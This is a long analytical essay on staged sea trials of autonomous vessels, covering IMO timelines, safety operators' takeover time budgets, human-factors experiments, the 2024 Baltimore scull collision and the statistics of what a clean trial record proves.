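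The timetable is also in dispute. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the official plan to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and proposed 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, with the option of revisiting it. For developers, the later date would mean four more years in which each flag state negotiates its own criteria.

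The committee's next session, MSC 112, is due to draw up the framework, a reporting template and a specification for the shared data store. It meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so there was no outcome in early December. Of the three, the template matters most for staged trials. If it requires programmes to report interventions and encounters as well as hours, their evidence will become comparable for the first time.

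### Why developers work in stages

The best argument for staging is that new software fails most often at the start, when it is steering a rubber boat that does little damage if it hits a quay. Arnaoot contrasts this with the container ship Ever Given, which blocked the Suez Canal for six days in 2021. The proposed boat would also earn money by carrying documents or sampling water around the port, and the changing jobs would expose the software to more varied situations than a fixed test course.

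Testing in stages also reveals problems while the design can still change. MEGURI's 2022 voyages revealed such problems in berthing and shore supervision. Finding problems early matters more for ships than for cars because, as NYK points out, ships are difficult to test with full-scale prototypes. A shipbuilder who finds a basic fault at the last stage may have already built the only hull.

Public trust also matters. The foundation's executive director called a solid track record the most important thing for bringing autonomous navigation into use. Passengers and unions can reasonably ask to see a vessel work with its crew aboard before anyone proposes removing them. But a track record can build trust faster than the evidence justifies, particularly when the developer publicizes successful voyages and leaves out the human interventions.

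These benefits require only that failures happen early and do little harm, so a gate does not have to prove that the vessel is safe.

### Whether a harder stage covers an easier one

Treating a passed gate as proof that a vessel is safe in all easier waters also assumes that a vessel which can handle a harder stage can handle the easier ones. Arnaoot relies on a version of this assumption in arguing that the rubber boat should avoid collisions without needing other ships to manoeuvre, because a boat that is safe without their cooperation will also be safe with it.

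Reversing the crossing encounter from the previous section gives a counterexample. The autonomous vessel again heads north at 10 knots, but the cargo ship is now two nautical miles ahead and two to the west, heading east at 10 knots. The cargo ship has to give way. Suppose the autonomous vessel does not rely on her doing so and immediately turns 40 degrees to port to pass behind her. The ships pass 0.97 nautical miles apart if the cargo ship holds her course, and also if she turns 40 degrees to starboard while the autonomous vessel holds its course. If both turn, they collide after eight and a half minutes.

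In practice one of the vessels would probably notice and correct, and Rule 17 requires a stand-on vessel to avoid turning to port in this situation if circumstances allow. But the autonomous vessel's manoeuvre, which works when the other ship does not respond, fails when that ship follows the rules, so trials among unresponsive ships would not have revealed the problem.

The same difficulty arises with waters. How hard they are depends on several things that vary separately: the number of vessels, how predictable they are, how easily the sensors detect them, the waves, the visibility, the room to manoeuvre and the distance from help. The open ocean has few vessels but high waves and no technician nearby. A quiet river has flat water but also rowers, who sit low, may be facing backwards and do not usually broadcast their position. Arnaoot notes that radar can miss small or non-metallic objects.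 A system that has crossed an ocean by tracking steel ships may never have had to detect a rowing boat.

One stage fully covers another only if it is at least as demanding in every respect. If two stretches of water differ in k independent respects, and each is equally likely to be the harder one in any given respect, the chance that one of them is harder in all k is 2 × (1/2)^k. With five respects, that is about 6%. The true figure will be higher because difficulties tend to occur together, as when a busy port is also cramped. Still, in most pairs, each stretch of water will have some difficulty that the other lacks.

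Existing programmes order the stages differently, and both orders are defensible. Arnaoot leaves international voyages until last, which postpones trials in the waters where a breakdown is hardest to fix. The ore carrier study by Polaris and Avikus starts with the open ocean, where light traffic makes it safest to leave the bridge empty, and so postpones trials in the waters where a collision is most likely. The Maritime Executive reports that the ore carrier team will use the ship's own operating data and crew response times to decide where people must return to the bridge.

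Arnaoot's controller moves from a rubber boat to a 15-metre craft and then to a ship of up to 100 metres, and engineers modify it each time. In simulation, the framework requires every case to be run again after any modification. It does not apply that rule to the change of hull, although a 100-metre ship turns and stops very differently from a rubber boat.

A planner can keep the stages without reducing difficulty to a single level. The record for each gate should list the range covered for each condition, such as wave height, visibility, types of vessel and number of encounters. IMO's Code already requires a ship's declared operating conditions to cover the area, the traffic and the environmental limits, so the team can compare the two lists and treat any declared condition without a matching trial as a gap. Where possible, each new stage should change only one or two of these conditions,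 so that the team can trace a failure to its cause. The team should also keep running a few tests in quiet water after the vessel has moved on to the harbour.

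## Relying on a person to prevent the collision

A vessel that has passed a gate may still have serious faults. Whether a safety operator can stop them from causing a collision depends largely on how much time the encounter allows. Planners can calculate that time before a trial, and in some encounters it is only a few seconds.

### Building a time budget

In an intervention, the safety operator notices that something is wrong, understands the situation, decides what to do and works the controls, and then the vessel responds. Takeover time ends with the control action, so it leaves out the vessel's response. The operator's time budget is therefore the time left before the collision minus the time the vessel needs to stop or turn clear.

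Suppose an autonomous boat is heading for an anchored barge at v = 5 metres per second, about 10 knots, and the first sign that the software has failed to detect the barge comes when the boat is 150 metres from it. If the boat slows at a = 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs v²/2a, or 25 metres, to stop. The tester also wants 10 metres to spare. That leaves 115 metres, which the boat covers in 23 seconds.

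If the barge is replaced by a second boat coming the other way at the same speed, the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The second boat also travels another 50 metres in the 10 seconds the autonomous boat takes to stop. The budget falls to (150 − 25 − 50 − 10) / 10, or 6.5 seconds, and the second boat still has to steer around the stopped one. The tester controls only the autonomous boat's speed, but limiting it is probably the cheapest safety measure a trial can have, and halving it raises the budget to 14.5 seconds.

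Larger ships usually avoid each other by turning, and they have minutes to do it. In the crossing encounter in the first section, the ships would collide after 12 minutes. To pass half a nautical mile clear with a 40-degree turn, the autonomous vessel has to begin turning at least 6.2 minutes before the collision. If the software normally turns with 8 minutes left, the safety operator can use only the last 1.8 of the almost 6 minutes before that deadline. Until the software is due to turn, a working system and a broken one look the same from the bridge, since both hold their course.

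An operator who steps in sooner will often override software that was about to act correctly, and the team doesn't learn what it would have done. The test plan should therefore state when the team expects the software to act and by when the operator must take over. If the time between them is shorter than a realistic takeover time, the team can't count the operator as a safeguard for that encounter. In Arnaoot's bench example, two fast boats meet 5 seconds after detection, which is too soon for a human safeguard.

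### How the operator's position changes the budget

A safety operator at the helm can intervene fastest. The operator can feel the hull begin to turn and hear the engine. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, points out that remote operators lack these physical cues and depend more on the technology. But being on board only helps if the operator is near the controls, because someone asleep in a cabin or repairing a pump has to get to the bridge first.

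In an escort boat, at least one person also has to steer the escort and keep it clear of the vessel under test. The crew can easily spot a wrong turn from outside the vessel, but they may not know what its software has detected. They are also in danger. During US Navy tests in 2025, an accident involving an autonomous boat threw a captain into the water, according to Marine Link's *The US Navy has built a drone fleet* (2025).

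An operator ashore has less time to intervene because the video and commands are delayed. If each delay is one second, the 6.5-second budget above shrinks to 4.5 seconds. In the crossing encounter, the same delays take up only 2 of the 108 seconds. Remote supervision is therefore easier to justify for slow ships in open water than for small boats near a quay.

Losing the link altogether is worse, because even an attentive operator can no longer intervene. In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, a study for the Dutch waterways agency, Schipper and Hijdra (2025) assumed an empty wheelhouse and a qualified operator ashore. They listed the tasks involved in sailing an inland vessel and looked for how each could go wrong. They identified 11 areas of risk and treated total failure of the data connection as a critical concern unless proven otherwise. They conclude that a competent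 operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback that can hold a safe position or track.

Another risk is a failed handover of control between the wheelhouse and the shore, whether planned or in an emergency. A trial with people in both places needs a clear rule about who has control. Otherwise each side may assume the other is about to act.

On small craft, a stop switch that sends a command when somebody presses it won't work if the radio fails. A safer design has the escort or the shore station send a continuous signal, and the vessel stops when it loses that signal. There is still a short delay before the vessel treats the signal as lost. At 5 metres per second, a boat that waits 3 seconds travels 15 metres before it begins to slow down.

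### How quickly people take over

Shyshova and colleagues ran the first takeover experiments for highly automated inland vessels in 2024. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) report in *Foundation models on the bridge* that, based on these experiments, takeover times of more than 20 seconds can be expected even in simplified scenarios. That would be nearly all of the time budget for the anchored barge and three times the budget for the oncoming boat.

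Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, fixed the time available and counted the participants who managed to take over. Sixteen licensed navigators and 16 regular video-game players supervised a simulated milliAmpere2, the Trondheim ferry. The ferry stopped by itself to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of a second boat. The second boat hit it after either 20 or 60 seconds unless the participant took over.

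The experiment also varied how long participants had been watching, whether they received a warning, and whether they supervised one ferry in light traffic or three in heavier traffic. The share who took over before the collision was:

| Time available | One ferry, warning | One ferry, no warning | Three ferries, warning | Three ferries, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
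| 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With thirty-two people across eight combinations, each percentage depends on only a few runs. The design also can't separate the effect of extra ferries from that of extra traffic, because the two always increased together. Still, the change from everyone to no one is large, and it happened only when time was short.

Some of these participants took over within 20 seconds. This need not contradict the inland result, because Cheng and colleagues stopped the clock when the participant switched to manual control, and a person can press that button before knowing what to do next. They called a takeover adequate only if, at that moment, the ferry was still separated from both boats by more than the combined length of the two craft, about 15 metres. In their model, the chance of an adequate takeover is 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds.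 So although everybody in the 60-second runs took over in time, roughly three in ten did so with too little room.

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider experiment of the same design, also with 32 participants. Each person first responded to a problem that the automation had detected and then had to detect one alone. People did worse when they supervised three vessels, had 20 seconds to respond, or lacked a decision support system. The experiment found no difference in performance between the navigators and the gamers. The two papers share a laboratory and several researchers, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be.

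Besides having more screens to watch, an operator supervising several vessels may mistakenly attribute information about one vessel to another, an effect Man and Persson describe as "carryover". The operator could then respond promptly, but with the right action for a different ship. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one person can supervise several vessels robustly in realistic conditions. This lack of evidence will matter for staffing once fleets grow.

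### Whether they take over at the right moments

A fast response helps little if the operator intervenes in the wrong encounters. Another Norwegian simulator experiment tested whether operators intervene in the right ones. Seven second-year deck officers each went through the same eight scenarios, for 56 runs. The researchers chose the scenarios from 1,010 real ferry crossings of Storfjorden, a fjord three to four nautical miles wide. The officer supervised an 80-metre container ship and came to the bridge only when the system announced a difficult situation. A chart showed the system's proposed manoeuvre, and the officer had one to two minutes to accept it or take over. Independent experts had already judged which proposals were unsafe or inappropriate, and intervention was the right answer in half of the runs.

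The officers did well in simple traffic, where they could tell from the planned route what the system was trying to do. Their judgement was less reliable in complicated traffic. In one scenario all seven correctly intervened. In another, five of the seven took over from a system that was performing acceptably, and two of those interventions led to a close-quarters situation. In interviews afterwards, the officers responsible were unaware of this and believed they had acted well.

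The officers also differed a great deal. One intervened in seven of the eight scenarios, catching every bad manoeuvre but also overriding three of the four good ones. Another intervened only twice, and so missed at least two of the four cases that needed it. The officers' own ratings of how well they understood the system had no visible relation to how often they were right, so a developer can't pick good safety operators by asking them whether they understand the software.

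The experiment had only seven participants, none of whom had worked with the system before, and it gave them an unusually high proportion of bad manoeuvres. In a real trial, perhaps one encounter in 1,000 needs an intervention. An operator who wrongly overrides one in ten of the others would make about 100 unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, and any of those 100 could create a new danger.

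### How long it takes to fetch the captain

Large autonomous ships may keep a small crew who rest or do other work until the system calls them. Captains already face a similar situation when a junior officer calls them to the bridge, because they have to take over a moving ship without having followed what led up to the call. To gather evidence on such takeovers, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about these calls in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*.

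In their most stressful case, the captains reported taking an average of 3.1 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, with an average of 8.1 minutes available. For their most recent call, the averages were 3.2 and 10.3 minutes. These averages leave time to spare, but in a separate question about emergencies in general, the longest response time reported was 10 minutes, which is more than the average time available in the stressful cases. A ship at 18 knots covers three nautical miles in 10 minutes.

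Longer experience made no difference to the reported times, but the quality of the handover seemed to matter. In the 37 most stressful cases, captains rated the junior officer's handover effective 27 times and ineffective once. They rated the bridge alarms effective 18 times and ineffective 11 times. An autonomous ship with nobody on watch would lose the officer's handover, which the captains rated more highly.

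These are recollections from a small group, and they include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console ashore would not need to make. They are most relevant to proposals like the Polaris study's empty bridge, where the system would have to call a crew member early enough for them to arrive from elsewhere on a very large ship.

### The Baltimore collision

On 7 August 2024, a developer was testing a 16-foot autonomous vessel on a 100-yard track in the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The test was about 48 hours into a planned 72. The crew watching it from an escort boat had been reduced from three people to two. The vessel's collision avoidance system was off because the escort boat was within its detection area.

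A rower in a 27-foot scull approached the vessel while both watchers were distracted. The rower jumped into the river moments before the impact, and the vessel cut the scull in half. Nobody was injured. The U.S. Coast Guard published the case as findings of concern, a notice warning the industry about hazards found in an investigation. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that the investigators identified five contributing factors.

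The two craft were closing at about 12.5 knots, or 6.4 metres per second. In 20 seconds they would cover roughly 130 metres, more than the 91-metre length of the whole test track. A watcher who first noticed the scull one track length away would have had 14 seconds before the collision, and the vessel would have needed some of that time to stop or turn.

The 20-second figure comes from experiments with inland vessels, and people outdoors beside a small boat with a stop switch might react faster. But any takeover time starts only once somebody is looking, and neither watcher at Baltimore was looking.

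Losing the third watcher may have mattered more than it seems. If each person is distracted 10% of the time, independently of the others, three people would all be distracted at once for 0.1% of a 72-hour test, or about 4 minutes. Two people would both be distracted for 1% of the test, or about 43 minutes. Both figures are probably too low, because people on a small boat talk to each other and tend to look at the same thing, so their distractions are not independent.

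The developer had an escort boat there to prevent collisions, but its presence was the reason for switching off the collision avoidance system, which might have prevented this one. With the system off, the watchers were the rower's only protection rather than a backup. The team could have kept the escort outside the detection area, moved the watchers ashore, or made the software ignore the escort's known position. Each option has a drawback. For example, people on a distant escort see less, and software that ignores one patch of water will also miss a scull inside it.

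At Baltimore, the length of the test, the smaller crew and the disabled system were all in place before anyone looked away, so the inattention of two people does not explain the whole accident. The University of York's *Boundaries of autonomy* describes shadow trials with maritime practitioners that tested how operators ashore could act as a safeguard for autonomous vessels. One concern it identified was that these operators could be unfairly blamed when automation breaks down.

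Similar accidents have happened since. Three days later, an autonomous SeaTrac vessel struck a 45-foot pleasure craft off Monroe, Michigan, and the two had to be towed ashore still stuck together. The SeaTrac vessel may not have been on trial, but the Coast Guard asked about its lighting and collision avoidance system (NOAA, 2024). In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix the computer fault, a second drone boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck, Marine Link reports. A fault on one vessel is likely to distract the people supervising a trial from another vessel.

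### Why better software can weaken its supervisor

People are worse at catching failures that almost never happen. According to DefenseScoop, the US Navy's uncrewed ships at one point needed a human intervention of concern about once every 42 hours. Problems with perception and autonomy required one about every four days, or once in every 12 eight-hour watches. If the developers made the software ten times more reliable, that would fall to once in every 120 watches, and many safety operators would finish a trial without having to take over for a real problem.

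Such operators get little practice at handling the vessel and have good reason to expect the software to cope. When it does fail, the situation will probably be difficult, because the developers have already fixed the failures that occurred in easy ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch* lists as a benefit of automation that a system does not get tired or run out of attention. Staged trials therefore divide the work oddly, since they give the machine the steering, which people do fairly well, and leave the continuous watching to a person.

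The maritime evidence that attention declines is weaker than this suggests. Veitch and colleagues found that 30 minutes of passive monitoring affected boredom more than 5 minutes did, but had only minor effects on performance. In the analysis by Cheng and colleagues, the longer wait did not significantly change takeover time, although it did affect how much room was left at takeover. Neither result is a good guide to a three-day test, because half an hour is short by comparison and people who have come to a laboratory for an experiment expect something to happen.

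A trial can become safer even as its safety operator gets worse at intervening. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator initially misses 5% of dangerous failures. The software then improves until it fails a tenth as often, while the operator, now out of practice, misses 25%. Collisions fall by half. A planner who assumed that the operator still missed only 5% would expect them to fall by nine-tenths, and would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five. A team therefore has to measure its operators' miss rate again after the software improves.

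### Remedies and their gaps

Alerts have the best experimental support. In the Trondheim ferry experiment, a warning raised the share of timely takeovers from zero to 75% among people who were supervising three ferries and had 20 seconds to take over. However, a system can only warn about what it has detected. If the software mistakes a scull for a patch of waves, the vessel will continue on its course without an alert, and an operator who has come to rely on alerts may be less likely to look up. A separate sensor with its own alarm would help if it doesn't miss the same objects.

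An early alert gives the operator longer to think, but it will more often be false because traffic is hard to predict far ahead. The captains' low opinion of bridge alarms suggests that a sound and a flashing light are not enough. An alert should at least identify the object and show where it is and what the vessel is about to do.

Shorter watches are a sensible response to fatigue, but none of the experiments above shows how short they should be. Shorter watches also add handovers, and Schipper and Hijdra list inadequate briefing during a handover as a separate risk. A 72-hour test has 17 handovers with four-hour watches and 71 with one-hour watches. If two or more watchers are on duty together, the team can relieve them at different times so that somebody always knows what has happened in the last hour. It is simpler to split a three-day test into several shorter ones, unless its purpose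 is to find faults that appear only after long running.

A minimum crew works best as a condition for continuing the trial. If the plan requires three watchers and one leaves, the vessel stops until a replacement arrives. At least one person should have no job other than looking out, because extra people are little help if they are all busy with the same broken computer. This staffing is expensive, since covering 72 hours with three watchers at a time takes 216 hours of work, not counting repairs or steering.

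Teams can also train their safety operators and check the result. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) did this in a bridge simulator, studying how 60 seafarers recognised and diagnosed the failure of a sophisticated autopilot. A developer could do something similar during a trial by occasionally making the vessel miss a planned turn, with a soft target ahead and no warning to the operator. The developer should then compare the slowest takeover with the time budget, since an average hides the cases that end in a collision. The drills should come at irregular times, but operators who know about them will still be more alert than they would otherwise be.

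Another way to protect the public is to keep other boats away or at least tell them about the test, but this depends on the developer notifying the port. The U.S. Coast Guard has found several uncrewed operations in and near major West Coast port approaches that nobody had coordinated with the local Captain of the Port, according to Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels*. Notices don't reach every rower. And if the area is completely closed, the vessel meets none of the traffic that the later stages are supposed to test it against.

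That leaves the automatic fallback state, which can give the person more time to work out what is wrong. The draft of IMO's Code that Christensen and colleagues worked from also required the ship to notify the operator and allow immediate override. Stopping is the obvious fallback for many small craft, but in the Trondheim ferry experiment, stopping for one boat put the ferry in front of the next.

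Christensen and colleagues therefore built a fallback that chooses among several short manoeuvres. It draws possible paths on the camera image, removes any that leave the water, and uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, to choose the most cautious path or hold position. The model can recognise hazards that ordinary collision avoidance software doesn't interpret, such as a burning boat or a flag that marks a diver. On 40 harbour scenes, it made better choices than simple rules based only on geometry and kept farther away from fires. In a run on the water, the sequence worked from the alert to an operator taking over with a joystick.

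The models that answered in under 10 seconds kept most of the understanding of slower ones. That is quick enough for a fire across the harbour, but at Baltimore's closing speed the scull would have come 64 metres nearer in 10 seconds. The system also uses only cameras, so it could fail in darkness or fog, when the operator's own view is poor too.

Any fallback is also software that chooses manoeuvres, so it needs its own trials. The team has to make the main system fail on purpose and check whether the fallback handles the situation safely, again with a safety operator as the last protection. The team should run these trials at low speed in wide water, where the operator has the most time to intervene, and use the developer's own boats as the traffic.

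## Working out what a clean trial record proves

The best record a trial can produce has no collisions and no interventions. It is also the simplest to analyse, because nobody has to guess what the vessel would have done if the safety operator had not intervened.

### The upper limit from a clean record

Let λ be the vessel's true failure rate, in failures per hour, and T the total trial time, in hours. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λT). An unreliable vessel can therefore pass by luck, so testers calculate the highest failure rate at which a clean record is still plausible. They commonly treat a chance below 5% as implausible. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/T.

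The 95% means that a vessel with a rate above the limit would fail at least once in more than 95% of such trials. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this particular vessel is below the limit, but that chance also depends on how likely the vessel was to be below the limit before the trial.

A trial with no failures rules out only rates worse than one failure in a third of the trial's length, so a short trial can't support a claim about years of service. Arnaoot's first gate requires 5,000 clean miles in simulation, which rules out rates worse than about one failure per 1,670 miles, or roughly a week at 10 knots. The last phase requires 50,000 miles without a collision, which rules out rates worse than one collision in about ten weeks of continuous sailing. If none of milliAmpere2's 400 canal crossings went wrong, they rule out rates worse than one failure per 133 crossings, or about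 one week of its three-week service.

A planner can also start from a target collision rate and calculate the trial hours needed to demonstrate it. Showing that a vessel has at most one collision per million hours takes about three million collision-free hours. Ten vessels running continuously would need 34 years, assuming the team can pool their records.

One collision during the trial raises the requirement. The equation becomes e^(−λT)(1 + λT) = 0.05, which gives λT = 4.74.

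| Collisions during the trial | Exposure needed, as a multiple of the target interval | Ten vessels, target of one per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 34 years |
| 1 | 4.74 | 54 years |
| 2 | 6.30 | 72 years |

The team has to choose its row before the trial. Suppose it plans for three million clean hours, has a collision, and extends the trial to 4.74 million hours. A vessel exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn against such extensions in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a review of ways to shorten road tests of automated driving. A sequential test avoids the problem by fixing the stopping rule for every possible number of failures in advance. But Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, it needs less driving than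 an ordinary clean test only if the tester accepts about a 92% or higher chance of rejecting a good system.

Even the ordinary test fails many vessels that are safer than required. A vessel with half the permitted collision rate has only a 22% chance of completing the three million hours without a collision. To have a 95% chance of passing, a vessel needs a collision rate about 58 times lower than the permitted rate.

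A million hours is only a round number, and the target should come from the collision rate of the crewed ships that autonomous vessels would replace. Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions, reports 67 collisions in the UK accident investigators' figures for 2025, but not the hours the ships spent under way, which are needed to calculate a rate. If the figures covered 1,000 ships under way for 5,000 hours each, crewed ships had one collision per 75,000 hours, and showing that autonomous vessels match that rate would take about 220,000 clean hours. If they covered 10,000 ships, it would take 2.2 million. Ten vessels running without pause would need two and a half years in the first case and 26 years in the second. One collision during the trial would raise these to four years and 40 years.

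### What the calculation assumes

The formula holds only if failures are independent, and failures at sea can cluster. One fog bank might cause five in an afternoon, followed by a clean month. If failures always came in groups of five, there would be a fifth as many separate occasions to observe one, and a clean record would limit the failure rate only to 15/T.

The system must also stay the same during the trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software, so strictly speaking, any change to the software restarts the count. The next section considers what evidence might survive a change.

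Finally, the trial conditions have to resemble those in service. Suppose a vessel completes 3,000 hours without a failure, 2,700 in daylight and 300 at night. The formula gives an upper limit of one failure per 1,000 hours. But in service the vessel will operate at night half the time. In the worst case consistent with the record, every failure happens at night, at a rate of 3/300, or one per 100 hours. The vessel would then fail once per 200 hours in service, five times the limit from the formula. More daylight hours in the trial would not lower this rate, because it depends only on the 300 trial hours at night.

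### How interventions hide the outcome

Most trials include interventions, and after each one nobody can observe whether the software would have avoided a collision. A record with interventions and no collisions therefore puts an upper bound on the collision rate of the vessel and its operator together. A regulator deciding whether to remove the operator needs the rate for the vessel alone.

Suppose a trial has 40 interventions in 2,000 hours, close to the rate the US Navy's uncrewed ships once had. If 5% of them were necessary, meaning that the vessel would otherwise have collided, the operator prevented two collisions, which implies an unsupervised rate of one collision per 1,000 hours. If only 0.5% were necessary, the rate is one per 10,000 hours, but the log of interventions looks the same.

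Even if the team proved that none of the 40 interventions was necessary, that would not establish the lower rate. The operator would then have had no collisions to prevent in 2,000 hours, which gives an upper limit of one per 667 hours. If two interventions were necessary, the multiplier of 6.30 gives an upper limit of one per 318 hours.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against using the intervention rate to measure the safety of self-driving cars, even when it falls from month to month. Drivers sometimes take over because they distrust a car that is driving well, or because the ride is uncomfortable. They also overlook dangerous moments that end well by luck, and may miss more of them as the software improves. Judging safety by this rate also rewards a developer for reducing interventions rather than danger, since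 a test manager could immediately halve the rate by telling operators to wait longer before intervening.

A falling failure rate does not show that the latest update was an improvement. A bad update can raise the rate sharply, and a forecast based on past months will not reflect the increase until the next failure.

### Replaying the interventions

To find out which interventions were necessary, the team can replay each one in simulation. The replay starts just before the takeover, with the same software version and the recorded traffic, wind and current, and the software continues without the operator's command. Since small differences in timing can decide whether two vessels collide, the team should run each event many times with slightly different positions and speeds, and record how often the vessel collides.

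Suppose that in 34 of the 40 events, the vessel stays clear in every run. In two, it always collides, and in the other four, it collides only if the other skipper does nothing. The operator therefore prevented between two and six collisions, and the unsupervised collision rate lies between one per 1,000 hours and one per 333. The team should report both figures, because the difference depends on whether the other skippers would have acted, which the simulator can't test.

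The recording can't settle the question either. Once the operator turns the vessel, nearby skippers respond to that turn, so their recorded tracks no longer show what they would have done without it. The cameras and radar also record the view from the operator's course, so the simulator has to generate new images and echoes to follow the software's course. Betschinske and colleagues report that sensor and environment models are not yet realistic enough to replace road tests completely, and that even small inaccuracies can significantly change a simulated result.

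A replay built from the vessel's own tracks has a worse defect when the software failed to detect something, because the missed object is not in the log. If the software never detected a rowing scull, the replay shows the vessel continuing safely through empty water. The team needs separate data, such as camera and radar recordings from the escort boat, to add the scull to the replay.

The review should also include replays of some encounters in which nobody intervened. The vessel may have passed a kayak at five metres while the operator was looking elsewhere, and a review limited to interventions would miss it.

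### Why engineers doubted testing alone

The bound is much older than autonomous vessels. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers could expect to wait over a million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

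Ships do not need to meet that standard. A rate of one collision per million hours is 10,000 times higher and falls in the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. Typical sea trials are too short to demonstrate even the bottom of that range, one failure per 1,000 hours, which takes 3,000 clean hours, or 125 days of continuous operation.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate the chance that software with a clean record will keep running without failure. For an observer with no prior opinion about the software, the chance of a further t hours without failure, after t₀ clean hours, is t₀/(t₀ + t). The next clean period therefore has a 50:50 chance of lasting at least as long as the first. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of a full year of continuous service without failure is only about 10%.

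Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the most frequent faults appear first and each later repair improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

A developer cannot avoid long trials by installing two separate collision avoidance systems. If each missed one dangerous encounter in 1,000, and they failed independently, both would miss the same one only once in a million. The developer could then test each system over a few thousand encounters instead of testing the pair over three million. Butler and Finelli object that the independence is itself an assumption. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program were run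 on a million inputs, and coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every version, just as a low wooden boat in fog is hard for both a camera and a radar to detect. To show that two systems rarely fail together, the developer has to observe them together for as long as it would have to test a single system of the same reliability.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the argument to self-driving cars and concluded that demonstrating their safety would take millions or even billions of miles. Showing that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death, again found by dividing three by the target rate.

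Deaths are so rare, however, that comparing death rates takes many more miles than comparing crash rates. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop pointed out that, on RAND's graph, about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that those miles must include the same conditions, in the same proportions, as the human drivers' miles.

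### Counting near misses instead

Bishop's argument extends to events more common than collisions. Suppose a tester defines a near miss as a pass closer than 200 metres. If one near miss in 148 becomes a collision, then a limit of one collision per million hours is equivalent to a limit of one near miss per 6,700 hours. Showing that a vessel meets this limit takes about 20,000 hours without a near miss, instead of three million without a collision.

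Everything depends on the 148, and the tester can try to estimate it from the near misses themselves. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, fits a curve to how far inside 200 metres the vessels came and extends it to contact. The chance that a near miss becomes a collision is then

(1 + 200ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the typical depth inside the 200 metres and ξ describes how quickly the worst cases thin out. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) uses a formula of this kind for cars overtaking. With σ at 40 metres and ξ at zero, where the formula becomes e^(−200/σ), the answer is one in 148. If ξ is 0.1, it is one in 58, and if ξ is −0.1, it is one in 1,024. At −0.2 the formula makes a collision impossible.

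With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish these cases reliably. A vessel that only just met the target would take about 670,000 hours to produce that many. The tester could collect 100 near misses sooner by widening the definition to 500 metres, but would then have to extend the curve farther beyond the data.

Results for cars are nevertheless encouraging. Betschinske and colleagues cite work by Åsljung and colleagues, who used this approach on ordinary driving data. The approach predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than the zero-failure test, but its predictions depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness.

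A deeper objection for software is that the curve assumes collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. Littlewood and Strigini point out that digital systems do not respond smoothly, and that specific combinations of events cause their failures rather than too much of some measurable stress. A vessel could pass every ship it detects at half a mile and then hit a scull it never detected. I would trust near misses to show whether a vessel leaves enough room for the craft it detects, but not whether it fails to detect others.

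### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound is the same for a carefully engineered vessel and a hastily built one with the same trial record. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior belief about the failure rate, based on design reviews, simulation and earlier tests, and updates it with the trial record. But an engineer must usually choose a complete probability distribution for the unknown rate, and with few or no failures the result depends heavily on that choice.

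The conservative method of Zhao and colleagues asks for less. The engineer states only a goal ε and the confidence θ, before the trial, that the system meets it. The method then uses whichever distribution consistent with those statements gives the least favourable answer. For 95% confidence in a limit p that is less strict than the goal, the clean exposure needed is approximately

ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

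In the car example, p is the human fatality rate and ε is a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence in the goal (θ), the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10%, it rises to 476 million. The formula reduces the distance only if θ is above about 49%, and at 95% it requires no testing, because the engineer has already assumed what the testing was meant to show.

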